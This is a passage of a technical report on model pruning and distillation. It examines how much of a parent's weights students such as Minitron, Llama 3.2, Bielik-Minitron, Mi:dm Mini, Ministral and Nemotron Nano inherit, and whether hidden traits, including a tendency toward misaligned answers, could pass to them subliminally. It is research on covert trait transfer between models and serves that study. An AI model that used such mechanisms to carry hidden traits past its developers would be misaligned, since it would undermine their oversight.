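Muralidharan and colleagues tested whether the parent's weights help by comparing pruned models with one of similar size that started from random weights. After 1.8 billion tokens, the randomly initialized model's KL loss had fallen from 12.27 to 2.34, while the pruned models had reached between 0.37 and 0.49. Inherited weights therefore bring a student close to its teacher much sooner.

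A longer comparison, on models with 4 billion parameters, separates the effect of the weights from the effect of distillation:

| Starting weights | Retraining | Tokens | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | 150 billion | 46.2 | 24.4 |
| Random | Ordinary | 400 billion | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Pruned from Nemotron-4 15B | Ordinary | 150 billion | 50.9 | 24.6 |
| Pruned from Nemotron-4 15B | Distillation | 100 billion | 51.0 | 37.8 |
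| Pruned from Minitron 8B | Distillation | 100 billion | 52.0 | 42.5 |

Running the teacher takes extra computation, so distilling on 100 billion tokens takes about as much computation as ordinary training on 150 billion. Each MMLU question has four answers, so random guessing scores about 25. The pruned model with ordinary retraining scored no better than chance, even though it had inherited weights from a model that scored well above 60. On HellaSwag, the inherited weights gave a clear advantage, and distillation added almost nothing.

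The parent's weights can thus help with one ability and have no visible effect on another. The same may be true of traits. A student could inherit part of what makes its parent prefer owls but show no preference for them until distillation restores it.

The table has no model that combines a random start with distillation, but Sreenivas and colleagues included one when they pruned Mistral NeMo. They compared distillation starting from random weights, distillation after removing parts at random, ordinary retraining after removing the lowest-scoring parts, and the full method, which removes the lowest-scoring parts and then distills. Pruning gave a much better starting point than random weights, and distillation beat ordinary retraining. Inherited weights therefore still helped when the model also learned from a teacher's outputs, at least within the length of those runs.

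### When distillation makes a pruned model worse

Distillation does not always help a pruned model. In *Wiring Beats Blending*, Yenugula (2026) cut the open model Pythia 1.4B down to the dimensions of Pythia 410M. The pruned model kept all 24 layers but only half the hidden channels and half the neurons. It was then retrained on 30 million tokens, about 3,000 times fewer than the Minitron models received.

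Yenugula prepared the pruned weights in two ways before retraining. Rescaling multiplies a matrix by √(old number of inputs / new number of inputs), here √2, to make up for the inputs it has lost. Compensation adjusts the remaining weights so that they take over some of the work of the deleted ones. Suppose a matrix M reads from a row of units, of which pruning keeps the set K and deletes the set D. Apart from a small term that keeps the solution stable, the new matrix is

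M′ = M_K + M_D · Σ_DK · Σ_KK⁻¹

M_K and M_D are the columns of M that read from the kept and the deleted units. The Σ matrices measure how strongly the units' values vary together on sample text. The second term estimates each deleted unit's value from the remaining units, then passes the estimate through the deleted unit's old weights. Compensation works only where there is no normalization step between the deleted units and the matrix. In Pythia, this is true of two matrices in each layer, and most of the others are rescaled instead.

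The table gives each model's perplexity after retraining. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token, so lower is better.

| Starting weights | Ordinary retraining | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,359.4 | 1,311.3 |
| Pruned and rescaled | 93.9 | 103.5 |
| Pruned, compensated and rescaled | 88.2 | 80.8 |

In all three repetitions, distillation worsened the model that was only rescaled, by 5 to 17 points, and improved the compensated model. With so few repetitions, the size of the harm is uncertain.

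This does not contradict the Minitron results, since Yenugula tested far shorter training and a different loss. Half of the loss came from predicting the actual next token, and the other half was a KL divergence at a temperature of 2. Yenugula writes this divergence with the student first, as in the reverse KL that worked badly for Muralidharan and colleagues. But the loss alone cannot explain the harm, because the same loss helped the compensated model. The harm may instead occur because a badly damaged student cannot make good use of a teacher's full probabilities in its first few million tokens of training. Yenugula did not test whether the harm disappears with longer distillation.

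Yenugula's rescaled pruned model had inherited a great deal that its outputs did not show until it was retrained. Before any retraining, its perplexity was about 62,000, hardly better than the 66,000 of a model with random weights. After 30 million tokens in the main experiment, which used larger batches and no teacher, its perplexity had fallen to 86, while the random model's was still 1,519. Asking a freshly pruned student for its favourite animal would therefore be a poor test of whether it had inherited a preference.

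The pruned models' advantage shrinks with more training. After a billion tokens, they had a perplexity of about 40, compared with 57 for the random model. The Minitron models received far more training than that, so the effect of inherited weights on general performance may fade considerably over a full recovery run. These measurements don't show whether the weights' effect on the transfer of traits would fade too.

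Yenugula also compared the 1.4-billion-parameter model with the real Pythia 410M, which its developers trained separately on the same data. A linear map from the larger model's internal activity accounted for 84% of the variation in the smaller model's. The same kind of map between their token embeddings, the matrices with one row per token, accounted for only 25% to 39%. Models of the same family can evidently arrive at similar internal representations with quite different weights. A pruned student, unlike a separately trained model, has copies of the larger model's weights.

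Those copies are useful only if they stay in their original arrangement. Yenugula also built a small model by blending all the large model's channels and units into fewer new ones. The blended model ended at a perplexity of 1,055, compared with 356 for plain pruning without rescaling or compensation. Blending breaks operations that depend on particular units, such as the function each neuron applies to its own input. Structured pruning keeps whole units, so each remaining unit still has a counterpart in the large model.

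### Llama 3.1 and Mistral NeMo

When Sreenivas and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B directly as teachers on NVIDIA's own data, the students learned less well. The researchers suspect that token frequencies in NVIDIA's data differ too much from those in the teachers' original training data.

NVIDIA's solution, called teacher correction, was to fine-tune the teacher on the new data first, at one-fifth of the original peak learning rate. This reduced validation loss by more than 6% but changed the teacher's own abilities only slightly. For example, Mistral NeMo's MMLU score rose from 69.0 to 70.1, while its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 65.1 to 62.3.

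#### Which weights the students inherited

The published accounts don't fully settle whether the students' weights came from the original teachers or the corrected ones. The model card for one student, NVIDIA's *Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Width-Base*, describes it simply as pruned from Llama 3.1 8B. The paper's list of pruning recipes also gives Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral NeMo 12B as the starting models.

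Describing their method in the first version of the paper, from August 2024, Sreenivas and colleagues wrote that they fine-tuned the teacher "before pruning and distillation". The later version, NVIDIA's blog post about the Llama models and NVIDIA's tutorial all put this correction first. The students' weights therefore came from the corrected teachers. The accounts differ only on the length of the correction, which the blog post gives as 94 billion tokens for Llama and the first version of the paper as about 127 billion for Mistral NeMo.

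When distillation began, every weight a student had inherited was identical to the matching weight in its teacher. This is as close to a shared initialization as a pruned student can get. But the teacher did not change after the student was pruned from it, so it could not acquire a new trait to pass on.

The Mistral NeMo run in which NVIDIA corrected the teacher during distillation is closer to the experiments on subliminal learning, because the teacher moved away from the weights it shared with the student while the student was trained to match its changing outputs. But this cannot count as hidden transfer. Both models were training on the same text, so the student could have learned whatever the correction taught the teacher from that text and the teacher's probabilities for it.

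#### Removing layers or making them narrower

From the corrected Llama model, the researchers made a depth-pruned and a width-pruned student. For the depth-pruned student, they first tried cutting the 16 layers whose removal raised the loss least, wherever they were in the network. That model scored 50% on Winogrande, a two-choice test of common-sense reasoning, which is no better than guessing. Removing layers 16 to 31 as a block gave 59.5%, so they chose that block and kept the final layer, 32.

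Each student then trained on 94 billion tokens. The width-pruned base model did better on most tests, scoring 60.5 on MMLU against 58.7 for the depth-pruned one. The difference was greatest on GSM8K, where the scores were 41.2 and 16.8. That gap narrowed to 8.7 points after both models were trained to follow instructions, with scores of 79.8 and 71.1. The depth-pruned model was faster, handling about 2.7 times as many requests per second as Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 1.8 times for the width-pruned model.

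Sreenivas and colleagues report that the width-pruned model had a lower loss than the depth-pruned model immediately after pruning, but NVIDIA's blog post reports that its loss was higher. Both sources report that the width-pruned model did better after a short period of retraining.

#### The Mistral student and its later training

The researchers pruned Mistral NeMo only in width. The student, Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B, kept all 40 layers and trained on 380 billion tokens. It scored 69.5 on MMLU, roughly level with its teacher, and beat the teacher on GSM8K (58.5 to 55.7) and HumanEval (36.2 to 23.8), although it had trained only to match the teacher's probabilities. Sreenivas and colleagues think the training data is the likely reason. A student trained purely by distillation does not always behave like its teacher, and a difference in behaviour after recovery need not come from pruning.

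Sreenivas and colleagues made the chat versions of these models by fine-tuning the base students on mathematics and code, then on instructions, and finally in two rounds on preferences between answers. According to NVIDIA's *Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B Model Delivers Unparalleled Accuracy*, this alignment used two much larger models, Nemotron-340B-Instruct and Nemotron-340B-Reward. An unexpected trait in the chat model could therefore come from those models or the alignment data instead of from Mistral NeMo, so a test for inherited traits would be easier to interpret on the base model.

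### How much of a matrix survives

The published dimensions show how much a student inherits. Take one feed-forward matrix in Llama 3.1 8B, with a row for each of 14,336 neurons and a column for each of 4,096 hidden channels. It contains about 58.7 million weights. The width-pruned student keeps 9,216 of the rows and 3,072 of the columns. A weight survives only if pruning spares both its row and its column, so the surviving share is

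(9,216 / 14,336) × (3,072 / 4,096) = 0.643 × 0.75 = 0.482

The student therefore inherits about 28.3 million weights, or 48% of the matrix, even though it keeps 64% of the neurons and 75% of the channels. Other matrices lose less. The student keeps all 32 attention heads, so the matrices that map the hidden channels to the heads lose only a quarter of their weights. As a result, the whole student has 4.5 billion parameters, more than half as many as its parent.

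The same calculation for the other width-pruned models gives:

| Student | Parent | Hidden channels | Feed-forward neurons | Share of a feed-forward matrix that survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron 8B | Mistral NeMo 12B | 5,120 → 4,096 | 14,336 → 11,520 | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 → 3,072 | 14,336 → 9,216 | 48% |
| Minitron 8B | Nemotron-4 15B | 6,144 → 4,096 | 24,576 → 16,384 | 44% |
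| Minitron 4B | Minitron 8B | 4,096 → 3,072 | 16,384 → 9,216 | 42% |
| Yenugula's student | Pythia 1.4B | 2,048 → 1,024 | 8,192 → 4,096 | 25% |

The first round of pruning kept 44% of the positions in the teacher's matrix, and the second kept 42% of those, leaving Minitron 4B with only 19% of the original positions. Distillation between the two rounds also changed the weights in those positions.

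A weight that pruning keeps may have a different effect in the student even before retraining. A neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose a neuron has the weights 0.5, −0.2, 0.4 and 0.3, and its four input channels are 1, 2, 1 and 1. The sum is 0.8. If pruning removes the last channel, the sum falls to 0.5, although the three remaining weights are exact copies. In a width-pruned student, every neuron in every layer loses inputs this way, and the errors build up from one layer to the next.

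The depth-pruned Llama student keeps the teacher's first 15 layers and its final layer, the 32nd. Until retraining begins, the first 15 compute exactly what they compute in the teacher. The disruption starts at the final layer, which now receives the output of layer 15 instead of layer 31. The width-pruned student keeps part of every layer, but none of its layers works exactly as it did in the teacher.

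## Llama 3.2 1B and 3B

Meta's two small Llama 3.2 models have the same parent as NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, but Meta retrained them on up to almost 100 times as much text. If long retraining makes a pruned student too different from its parent for hidden traits to pass between them, these models are among the most likely to have changed that much. Meta published much less about its method than NVIDIA did, though outside researchers have since worked out part of Meta's method from the released weights.

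### From the parent to the base models

Meta cut both models from Llama 3.1 8B by structured pruning "in a single shot manner", according to its announcement, *Llama 3.2* (2024). The 1B model was therefore not cut from the 3B model, unlike Minitron 4B, which was cut from Minitron 8B. Meta also says that pruning involved "adjusting the magnitude of the weights and gradients" but does not explain what this means. If it resembled Yenugula's rescaling, some of the inherited weights were scaled copies of the parent's from the start.

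Meta then trained the students using logits from the parent and Llama 3.1 70B as targets for each token. The 70B model served only as a teacher. According to Meta's model card, *Llama-3.2-1B*, the training data was up to 9 trillion tokens of publicly available text. Meta calls this stage pretraining, although the students began it with pruned weights.

The 70B model probably did not score most of that text. Meta lists 86,000 GPU-hours for generating logits, separate from the 830,000 it spent on training the two students. Running a model on one token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ for the 70B model. The H100 chips that Meta used can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second at most, which gives an upper limit of

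86,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ / (1.4 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.2 × 10¹² tokens.

That is about a quarter of the 9 trillion tokens, and it assumes chips running at full speed with no time left for the 8B model. 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the limit. More than half of the text therefore had no targets from the 70B model, unless Meta counted some of this work as training. The 8B model needs about a ninth of the computation and could have scored all the text, but Meta does not say whether it used the 8B model that way or whether the students learned part of the text by ordinary next-token prediction.

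Meta also does not say how it combined the two teachers where it used both. If it gave their losses equal weight, the student's target for each token would be the average of the two teachers' probabilities, and a trait found in only one teacher would reach the student in a weaker form. For example, if the 8B model had an owl trait and gave "owl" a probability of 0.2, while the 70B model lacked the trait and gave it 0.1, the target would be 0.15.

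### Post-training and its unnamed teacher

Meta made the chat versions in several rounds, each with three steps. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on example answers. Rejection sampling generates several answers to a prompt and keeps the best. Direct preference optimization trains the model to favour the better of two answers.

Meta used synthetic data at this stage, but neither the announcement nor the model card names the model that generated it. *Llama Herd Expands*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the data came from Llama 3.1 405B, then the largest Llama model, but gives no source. The claim is plausible, since Meta had released the 405B model two months earlier, but it is second-hand. If it is correct, the chat models had a third teacher, but they were trained only on its sampled text and did not inherit its weights. As with Minitron, the base models are the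 better place to look for traits from the parent.

Meta did not repeat all of its risk tests on the small models. For chemical and biological weapons, it relied on tests of the 70B and 405B models, describing the small ones as "less capable derivatives". This is reasonable for abilities, which usually weaken as models get smaller, but a trait such as a tendency to give misaligned answers may not weaken. Meta warns that systems built on smaller models will have "a different alignment profile".

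Meta has also not published other details that matter for hidden traits, such as how it chose what to remove, the learning rate, and the number of tokens each student was trained on. It does not say whether the parent and the teachers were base models or chat models, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the copied weights already carried the effects of alignment training. NVIDIA's catalogue entry for the model, *Llama 3.2 1B*, lists the data collection and labelling methods as "Undisclosed".

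### What Meta could have copied

The models' dimensions, which Meta released in their configuration files, narrow down what the students could have inherited:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 32 | 28 | 16 |
| Hidden channels | 4,096 | 3,072 | 2,048 |
| Query heads | 32 | 24 | 32 |
| Key–value heads | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Head dimension | 128 | 128 | 64 |
| Feed-forward neurons per layer | 14,336 | 8,192 | 8,192 |
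| Input and output embeddings | Separate | Shared | Shared |

An attention head compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens, then brings in values from the tokens that match best. In Llama, query heads share keys and values in groups of four in the 8B model and groups of three in the 3B model. The heads are the same size in both models, so Meta could have made the 3B model's attention by dropping one query head from each group of four and copying the other three, except for their connections to the deleted channels.

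The 1B model has as many heads as its parent, but each is half the size, so none can be a complete copy. Meta may have kept half of each head. Llama keeps track of a token's position by rotating pairs of numbers within a head, each pair at its own speed. Apart from an adjustment for long texts, the speeds in a head with 64 numbers match those of every second pair in a head with 128, so keeping those pairs would have preserved much of how the parent's heads handle position. Meta may equally have built the smaller heads some other way, including from random weights.

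The embeddings also differ. Llama 3.1 8B uses one matrix to turn tokens into hidden channels and another to turn hidden channels into logits, while each student uses a single matrix for both. That matrix could have come from either of the parent's matrices or from a mixture, but it cannot match both. The student must therefore have started with weights unlike the parent's at the input, the output, or both. A mismatch at the output affects the student's logits directly.

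By the same calculation as for the Minitron models, a feed-forward matrix in the 3B model can contain at most 43% of the weights in the parent's corresponding matrix, and one in the 1B model at most 29%. The limit was 48% for the width-pruned Minitron student of the same parent, so the 3B model could have started with nearly as much of each matrix as that student.

### Tracing layers back to the 8B model

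The models' dimensions show only what Meta could have copied. To find out what it did copy, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) examined the weights themselves in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They tested whether two models began training from independent random weights. Two models count as independent even if one learned from the other's outputs, so a finding of dependence is meant to indicate inherited weights.

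The test that works across different architectures uses the feed-forward networks. In Llama, each of these computes

output = D · (σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

Here x is a token's list of numbers, σ is a fixed function, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. Each neuron has one row in the matrix G and one in the matrix U, so it produces two values for each token, the gate value and the up value. The matrix D maps the combined result back to the hidden channels.

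To compare two layers, the researchers run the same text through both models and record every neuron's gate values. They compute how similar each neuron in one layer is to each neuron in the other, then find the one-to-one pairing with the greatest total similarity. They repeat this with the up values to get a second pairing. If Meta copied a neuron, it copied the neuron's rows in G and U together, so both pairings should link it to the same neuron in the parent. In unrelated layers, the two pairings would agree only by chance. The comparison still works if the neurons have been shuffled, which can be done without changing a model's outputs.

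Zhu and colleagues measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation:

r = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of neurons and d is the difference between the positions that the two pairings assign to a neuron. Suppose there are four neurons, and the gate values pair them with neurons 2, 4, 1 and 3 of the other layer. If the up values give the same pairing, every d is zero and r is 1. If the up values instead pair them with neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4, the squared differences add up to 10 and r is 0.

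The researchers convert r into a number that behaves like a p-value, the probability of seeing at least this much agreement by chance. They have not proved that it is an exact p-value, but across 141 pairs of independently trained models, the results were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be.

#### The 3B model

The researchers compared each of the 8B model's 32 layers with each of the 3B model's 28, and counted a match when the p-value fell below 10⁻⁴. Chance alone would produce about 0.09 matches across the 896 comparisons. All 28 layers of the 3B model matched a layer of the 8B model, in the original order. Only layers 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the 8B model had no match.

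These gaps are exactly six layers apart, which suggests that Meta chose the layers by position rather than by an importance score. In the first layer, the neurons that the test matched were spread across the parent's 14,336, so Meta did not just keep the first 8,192. Meta could have selected neurons randomly or by careful scoring, since the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and either method could produce this spread.

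#### The 1B model

The test matched 13 of the 1B model's 16 layers to layers in the parent. Layers 1 to 6 match the parent's first six, layers 7 to 11 match its layers 9, 12, 15, 18 and 21, and layers 15 and 16 match its layers 31 and 32. Layers 12, 13 and 14 have no match.

If the pattern of taking every third layer continued, those three would have come from layers 24, 27 and 30. Meta may have copied them from there and then trained them until the trace fell below the threshold, or it may have filled the positions differently. The even spacing also fits Meta's statement that it cut the 1B model directly from the 8B model. The 3B model contains the same layers, but at positions 9, 11, 14, 16 and 19, which would be an odd, uneven selection.

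#### How strong the trace is

Zhu and colleagues ran the test on three other pruned models, including two Sheared-LLaMA models that another group had cut from Llama 2 7B:

| Student | Parent | Layers matched | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Minitron 4B, depth-pruned | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 of 16 | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B | Llama 2 7B | 32 of 32 | 10⁻⁹⁰ |
| Sheared-LLaMA 1.3B | Llama 2 7B | 23 of 24 | 10⁻⁵ |
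| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28 of 28 | 10⁻⁴ |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | 13 of 16 | 10⁻⁴ |

The Minitron result is a useful check, because the test found exactly the layers that NVIDIA reported keeping.

A match at 10⁻⁴ may reflect very little similarity. With this many neurons, a rank correlation of only 0.03 or 0.04 is enough to reach that threshold, and about 0.17 is enough to reach 10⁻⁹⁰ for the depth-pruned Minitron model. These are minimums, and the actual correlations could be much higher. The researchers give one precise figure for the Llama 3.2 models, 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰, which comes from comparing the first layers of the 1B and 3B models after replacing each feed-forward network with a newly trained substitute. The models' common origin is therefore clearly detectable, at least in the first layer.

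Meta's models might have a looser threshold because their longer retraining weakened the trace elsewhere. Width pruning alone does not seem to explain the difference, since Sheared-LLaMA 2.7B kept slightly less of each feed-forward matrix than Llama 3.2 3B and still passed at 10⁻⁹⁰. But the researchers do not explain their choice of thresholds, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The test result and Meta's own account leave little doubt that the 3B model came from the 8B model. No control directly tested whether a student with random starting weights could come to match the 8B model just by learning from its logits. The nearest is a pair of 7-billion-parameter OLMo models that the researchers trained on the same data from different random weights. At four points up to 18 billion tokens, the test gave results from 0.027 to 0.81, none of them close to a match. That control involved no distillation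 and far less training than Meta's, but it is hard to see why imitation would align the layers in order and skip exactly every sixth one.

### A detectable origin and a similar response to training

A trait passes subliminally only if training the student on outputs unrelated to the trait also strengthens the trait. The student can contain recognizable pieces of the teacher without this happening. It depends on how the retrained student's weights affect its outputs, which the test by Zhu and colleagues does not measure.

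The test leaves out the matrix D, for example. The gate and up values show what activates a neuron, and D determines how that neuron affects the rest of the network. Even if retraining changed D completely, the test would still match that layer with its counterpart in the parent.

In the earlier two-weight model, training the student on the number score raised the weight a by 0.05, and the owl score, which was equal to a, rose with it. Suppose the owl score is instead c · a, where c is an outgoing weight that started at 1 and that retraining may have changed. The same training then raises the owl score by 0.05 if c is still 1, leaves it unchanged if c has fallen to 0, and lowers it by 0.05 if c is −1. The results differ even though a can have the same origin in all three cases.

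The trace can survive even when all of a layer's weights are replaced. Zhu and colleagues took a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 7B and replaced its feed-forward networks one at a time with new ones, twice as wide and with random weights. They trained each new network to reproduce the old one's outputs on random inputs. The test still matched all 32 layers to the original Llama 2, with results from about 10⁻²⁶ down to 10⁻⁶¹⁴. A match therefore suggests that the neurons still have related functions, but it does not prove that particular weights have survived. Related functions give some reason to expect a similar response to training, but the test does not measure how similar.

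A common origin also doesn't guarantee similar outputs. Meta made Code Llama 7B by training Llama 2 7B further on code, and the researchers' tests easily identify the relationship. Yet the two models' next-token probabilities differed more than those of two independently trained models differed from each other. Llama 3.2 1B is also much less capable than its parent. The base model scores 32.2 on MMLU, not far above chance, compared with 58.0 for the 3B model and 66.7 for the 8B model. These figures don't rule out subliminal transfer, but they show how much a model can change while its origin stays detectable.

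Meta's students should be treated differently from NVIDIA's mainly because of the amount of retraining. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. Recovery distillation for the Minitron students of that model used 94 billion, about 0.6% as many. The Llama 3.2 students may have had up to 60% as many, which would be closer to a second pretraining run than to recovery training. A Minitron student has had much less opportunity to reorganize what it inherited, so a positive result there would not show that the 3B model still responds as its parent does. Only a training experiment on the Llama models themselves could show that.

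## Later models that are pruned in stages or after alignment training

Meta did not say whether the parent of its small Llama models was a base model or an aligned one, meaning a model also trained in how to answer people. Reports from 2025 and 2026 describe parents of both kinds, and only an aligned parent can pass on side effects of alignment training through its weights. The reports also describe different numbers of pruning rounds and different models used to write the text for later training.

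### One cut from a pretrained parent

Kinas and colleagues cut Bielik-11B-v3.0 by a third, from 11.04 billion parameters to 7.35 billion, to make the student model Bielik-Minitron-7B. The student keeps 40 of the parent's 50 layers and 11,264 of the 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward network, along with all the hidden channels and attention heads. Each remaining feed-forward matrix therefore has 79% of its original weights, a larger share than in any of NVIDIA's width-pruned Minitron models. Each remaining neuron also still receives input from all its original channels.

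Kinas and colleagues considered ten shapes for the student. One kept all 50 layers but only 8,192 neurons in each, which gave it almost the same total size. Its training was unstable, with sudden jumps in the gradient early in distillation.

For recovery distillation, they used the unpruned model as the teacher and forward KL divergence as the only loss. They raised the softmax temperature to give unlikely tokens more influence, but do not say by how much. The loss fell from about 1.12 to 0.89 over 8,000 steps, so the student still differed noticeably from its teacher at the end. They describe the training data as 8 million text samples and give no token count.

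The researchers then gave the student much the same post-training as its parent. They fine-tuned it on about 20 million instructions and dialogues, then on 114,000 preference examples, and finished with reinforcement learning on 143,000 tasks. The average scores on two sets of benchmarks show how much each step contributed:

| After | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning and distillation | 60.0 | 50.7 |
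| Supervised fine-tuning | 66.3 | 62.3 |
| Preference training | 66.5 | 62.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.6 | 62.5 |

The parent's chat version scores 65.9 on the Polish benchmarks. The finished student reaches about 95% of that score, but without the fine-tuning it would have reached only 77%. Much of the apparent recovery on these tests therefore came from new training data.

Kinas and colleagues seem to have pruned the pretrained version of Bielik, though they do not say so explicitly and sometimes call the chat version the parent. They list the two versions as separate models and describe the student after distillation as a base model. The large gain from fine-tuning also suggests that the student could not follow instructions well before it. If the parent was the pretrained version, its weights could not have passed on anything from the chat version's alignment.

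Similar post-training could still give the two chat models similar traits. One benchmark includes a score for European values, and the parent's chat version gets 11.5 and the student 10.3. This score comes closer to measuring a trait than a mathematics or reading score does, but it can't show whether the student inherited its answers or learned them in post-training.

### Pruning in stages

Muralidharan and colleagues gained nothing by repeating the scoring before retraining, but got better results when they retrained the model between two cuts. The Korean telecoms company KT also made two cuts to shrink Mi:dm 2.0 Base, which has 11.5 billion parameters, to Mi:dm 2.0 Mini, which has 2.3 billion. KT pruned the larger model before post-training. "Base" in its name refers to size, since KT also released an instruction-tuned model under that name.

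According to *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026), KT built the parent by enlarging a smaller model. It trained a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, duplicated some of the middle layers to reach 48, and trained it further. It chose layers that barely changed the direction of a token's list of numbers, the same kind that pruning with the Block Importance formula would remove. To make the small model, KT kept all 48 layers and narrowed them.

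The first cut produced Base-half, a model of about 5 billion parameters, which KT trained to imitate Base. KT then cut Base-half to 2.3 billion parameters and trained the result on the outputs of Base-half and Base in turn. KT chose two stages because a small student can learn poorly from a much larger teacher, and because running a large teacher throughout is expensive.

The two cuts together reduced the hidden channels from 4,096 to 1,792 and the feed-forward neurons from 14,336 to 4,608. The share of positions in a feed-forward matrix that survived both is

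(4,608 / 14,336) × (1,792 / 4,096) = 0.321 × 0.4375 = 0.14

That is less than the 19% for Minitron 4B, and as in that model, the first distillation had already changed the weights in those positions. Mini is more closely related to Base-half than to Base because its starting weights came directly from Base-half. If a shared initialization helps subliminal transfer, Base-half should pass hidden traits to Mini more easily than Base would. But a trait found only in Base would have to reach Base-half first, or pass directly from Base to Mini despite their more distant relationship.

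KT does not name the distillation loss or give the number of tokens, but it puts the computation for training Mini at 4.57 × 10²¹ operations. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, which gives

4.57 × 10²¹ / (6 × 2.3 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.3 × 10¹¹ tokens

This is about 330 billion tokens if the figure covers only the 2.3-billion-parameter model, and fewer if it also covers training Base-half. The total is about 2.6% of the computation KT reports for Base, not counting the computation used to run the teachers.

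To test the approach, KT pruned and distilled a trial model with 1.8 billion parameters and trained another of the same size from scratch. The distilled model scored 42.5 on MMLU, compared with 26.9 for the other, and needed about 4.5 times less computation. Their scores on Winogrande were similar, at 65.3 and 64.3. The model trained from scratch had neither inherited weights nor a teacher, so the test does not show which of these two helped.

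In post-training, KT fine-tuned several copies of a model on different mixtures of data, averaged their weights and then trained the result on preferences between answers. Other language models, which KT does not name, wrote many of the example answers. KT also used answers from an older model, Mi:dm 1.0, as examples of what to avoid. A trait in the finished Mini could come from any of this data.

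#### A student whose weights are mixtures

In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) at the French developer Mistral pruned the pretrained version of Mistral Small 3.1 in three stages, from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion, then 8 billion, then 3 billion. After each stage, they trained the pruned model with the original model as the teacher and forward KL divergence as the loss. Mistral reports 1 to 3 trillion tokens of training in total. The original model scores 81.0 on MMLU, compared with 79.4 for the 14-billion-parameter student, 76.1 for the 8-billion and 70.7 for the 3-billion.

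Mistral used principal component analysis to reduce the number of hidden channels, rather than choosing which ones to keep. This method finds the combinations of channels that vary most across sample text. If two channels always rise and fall together, for example, it keeps their sum and drops their difference. Each new channel is a mixture of old ones, so few of the student's weights are exact copies of the parent's.

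Re-expressing all the channels as combinations need not make a Ministral student less closely related to its parent. Apart from details of normalization, this step changes the weights but not the network's outputs. The damage comes from dropping combinations afterwards. The neurons inside each feed-forward network also stay separate, unlike those in Yenugula's blended model. Counting copied weights would therefore make the student look less like its parent than it is.

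### Pruning an aligned parent

NVIDIA pruned an already aligned model to make Nemotron Nano 9B v2. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes the parent as a 12-billion-parameter model with 62 layers, made up of 6 attention layers, 28 feed-forward layers and 28 Mamba-2 layers, which keep a running summary of earlier tokens.

NVIDIA pretrained the parent on 20 trillion tokens and then post-trained it on about 90 billion. The post-training combined supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, some of it guided by a model that scores answers for helpfulness. NVIDIA generated the example answers mainly with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, two models from other developers, so the parent could have picked up traits from both before NVIDIA pruned it.

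The first cut removed six layers. The second reduced the hidden channels from 5,120 to 4,480 and the feed-forward neurons from 20,480 to 15,680, leaving 67% of each remaining feed-forward matrix. Distillation used only the forward KL, with the original model as the teacher, and alternated with further alignment:

| Step | What NVIDIA did | Distillation tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Removed layers and distilled | 60 billion |
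| 2 | Narrowed the model and distilled | 76 billion |
| 3 | Trained on preferences, then by reinforcement learning | – |
| 4 | Distilled again | 0.4 billion |
| 5 | Trained on human preferences by reinforcement learning | – |
| 6 | Averaged the weights from steps 4 and 5 | – |

NVIDIA reports that the finished 9-billion-parameter model performs comparably to its 12-billion-parameter teacher on most benchmarks.

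For most of the distillation, 70% of the text came from the parent's post-training data and 30% from its pretraining data. In short trials, this mixture gave slightly better results in mathematics than a 50% or 90% share of post-training data. It probably also exposes the student to more of the parent's aligned behaviour, because the parent's probabilities after a user's question reflect how the aligned model would answer, while those on a web page mostly reflect how such pages continue.

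The text includes answers by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but in this step the student trains on the parent's probabilities and does not learn to reproduce the words of those answers. Distillation can therefore pass a habit of DeepSeek-R1 to the student only if the parent has picked it up to some degree.

Step 4, which comes after the student's own preference training, was meant to restore abilities that reinforcement learning had weakened. It could also restore a trait that the student had inherited and that step 3 had suppressed. The step is short, at 0.4 billion tokens, and NVIDIA did not test whether it restores such traits.

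NVIDIA also made a base model of the same shape by pruning the pretrained parent. It trained on about 480 billion tokens, all pretraining data, and scores 74.5 on MMLU, compared with 78.2 for its parent. Alignment of the 12-billion-parameter model could not have affected it, because the version from before alignment was both its parent and its teacher. But a pretrained model may still be influenced by other models, since NVIDIA's pretraining data included text generated by Qwen and DeepSeek models.

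Comparing the two students would not isolate the effect of the copied weights, because the one from the aligned parent also learned from an aligned teacher, trained on different text and went through its own alignment. Mistral's results suggest that developers may increasingly use different models as parent and teacher. In a trial with the 3-billion-parameter Ministral, Liu and colleagues found that an instruction-tuned teacher produced a student better at mathematics and coding than the pretrained teacher did. A developer could then prune a pretrained parent but distil from its aligned version, which would let alignment traits reach the student through the teacher's outputs but not through the copied weights.

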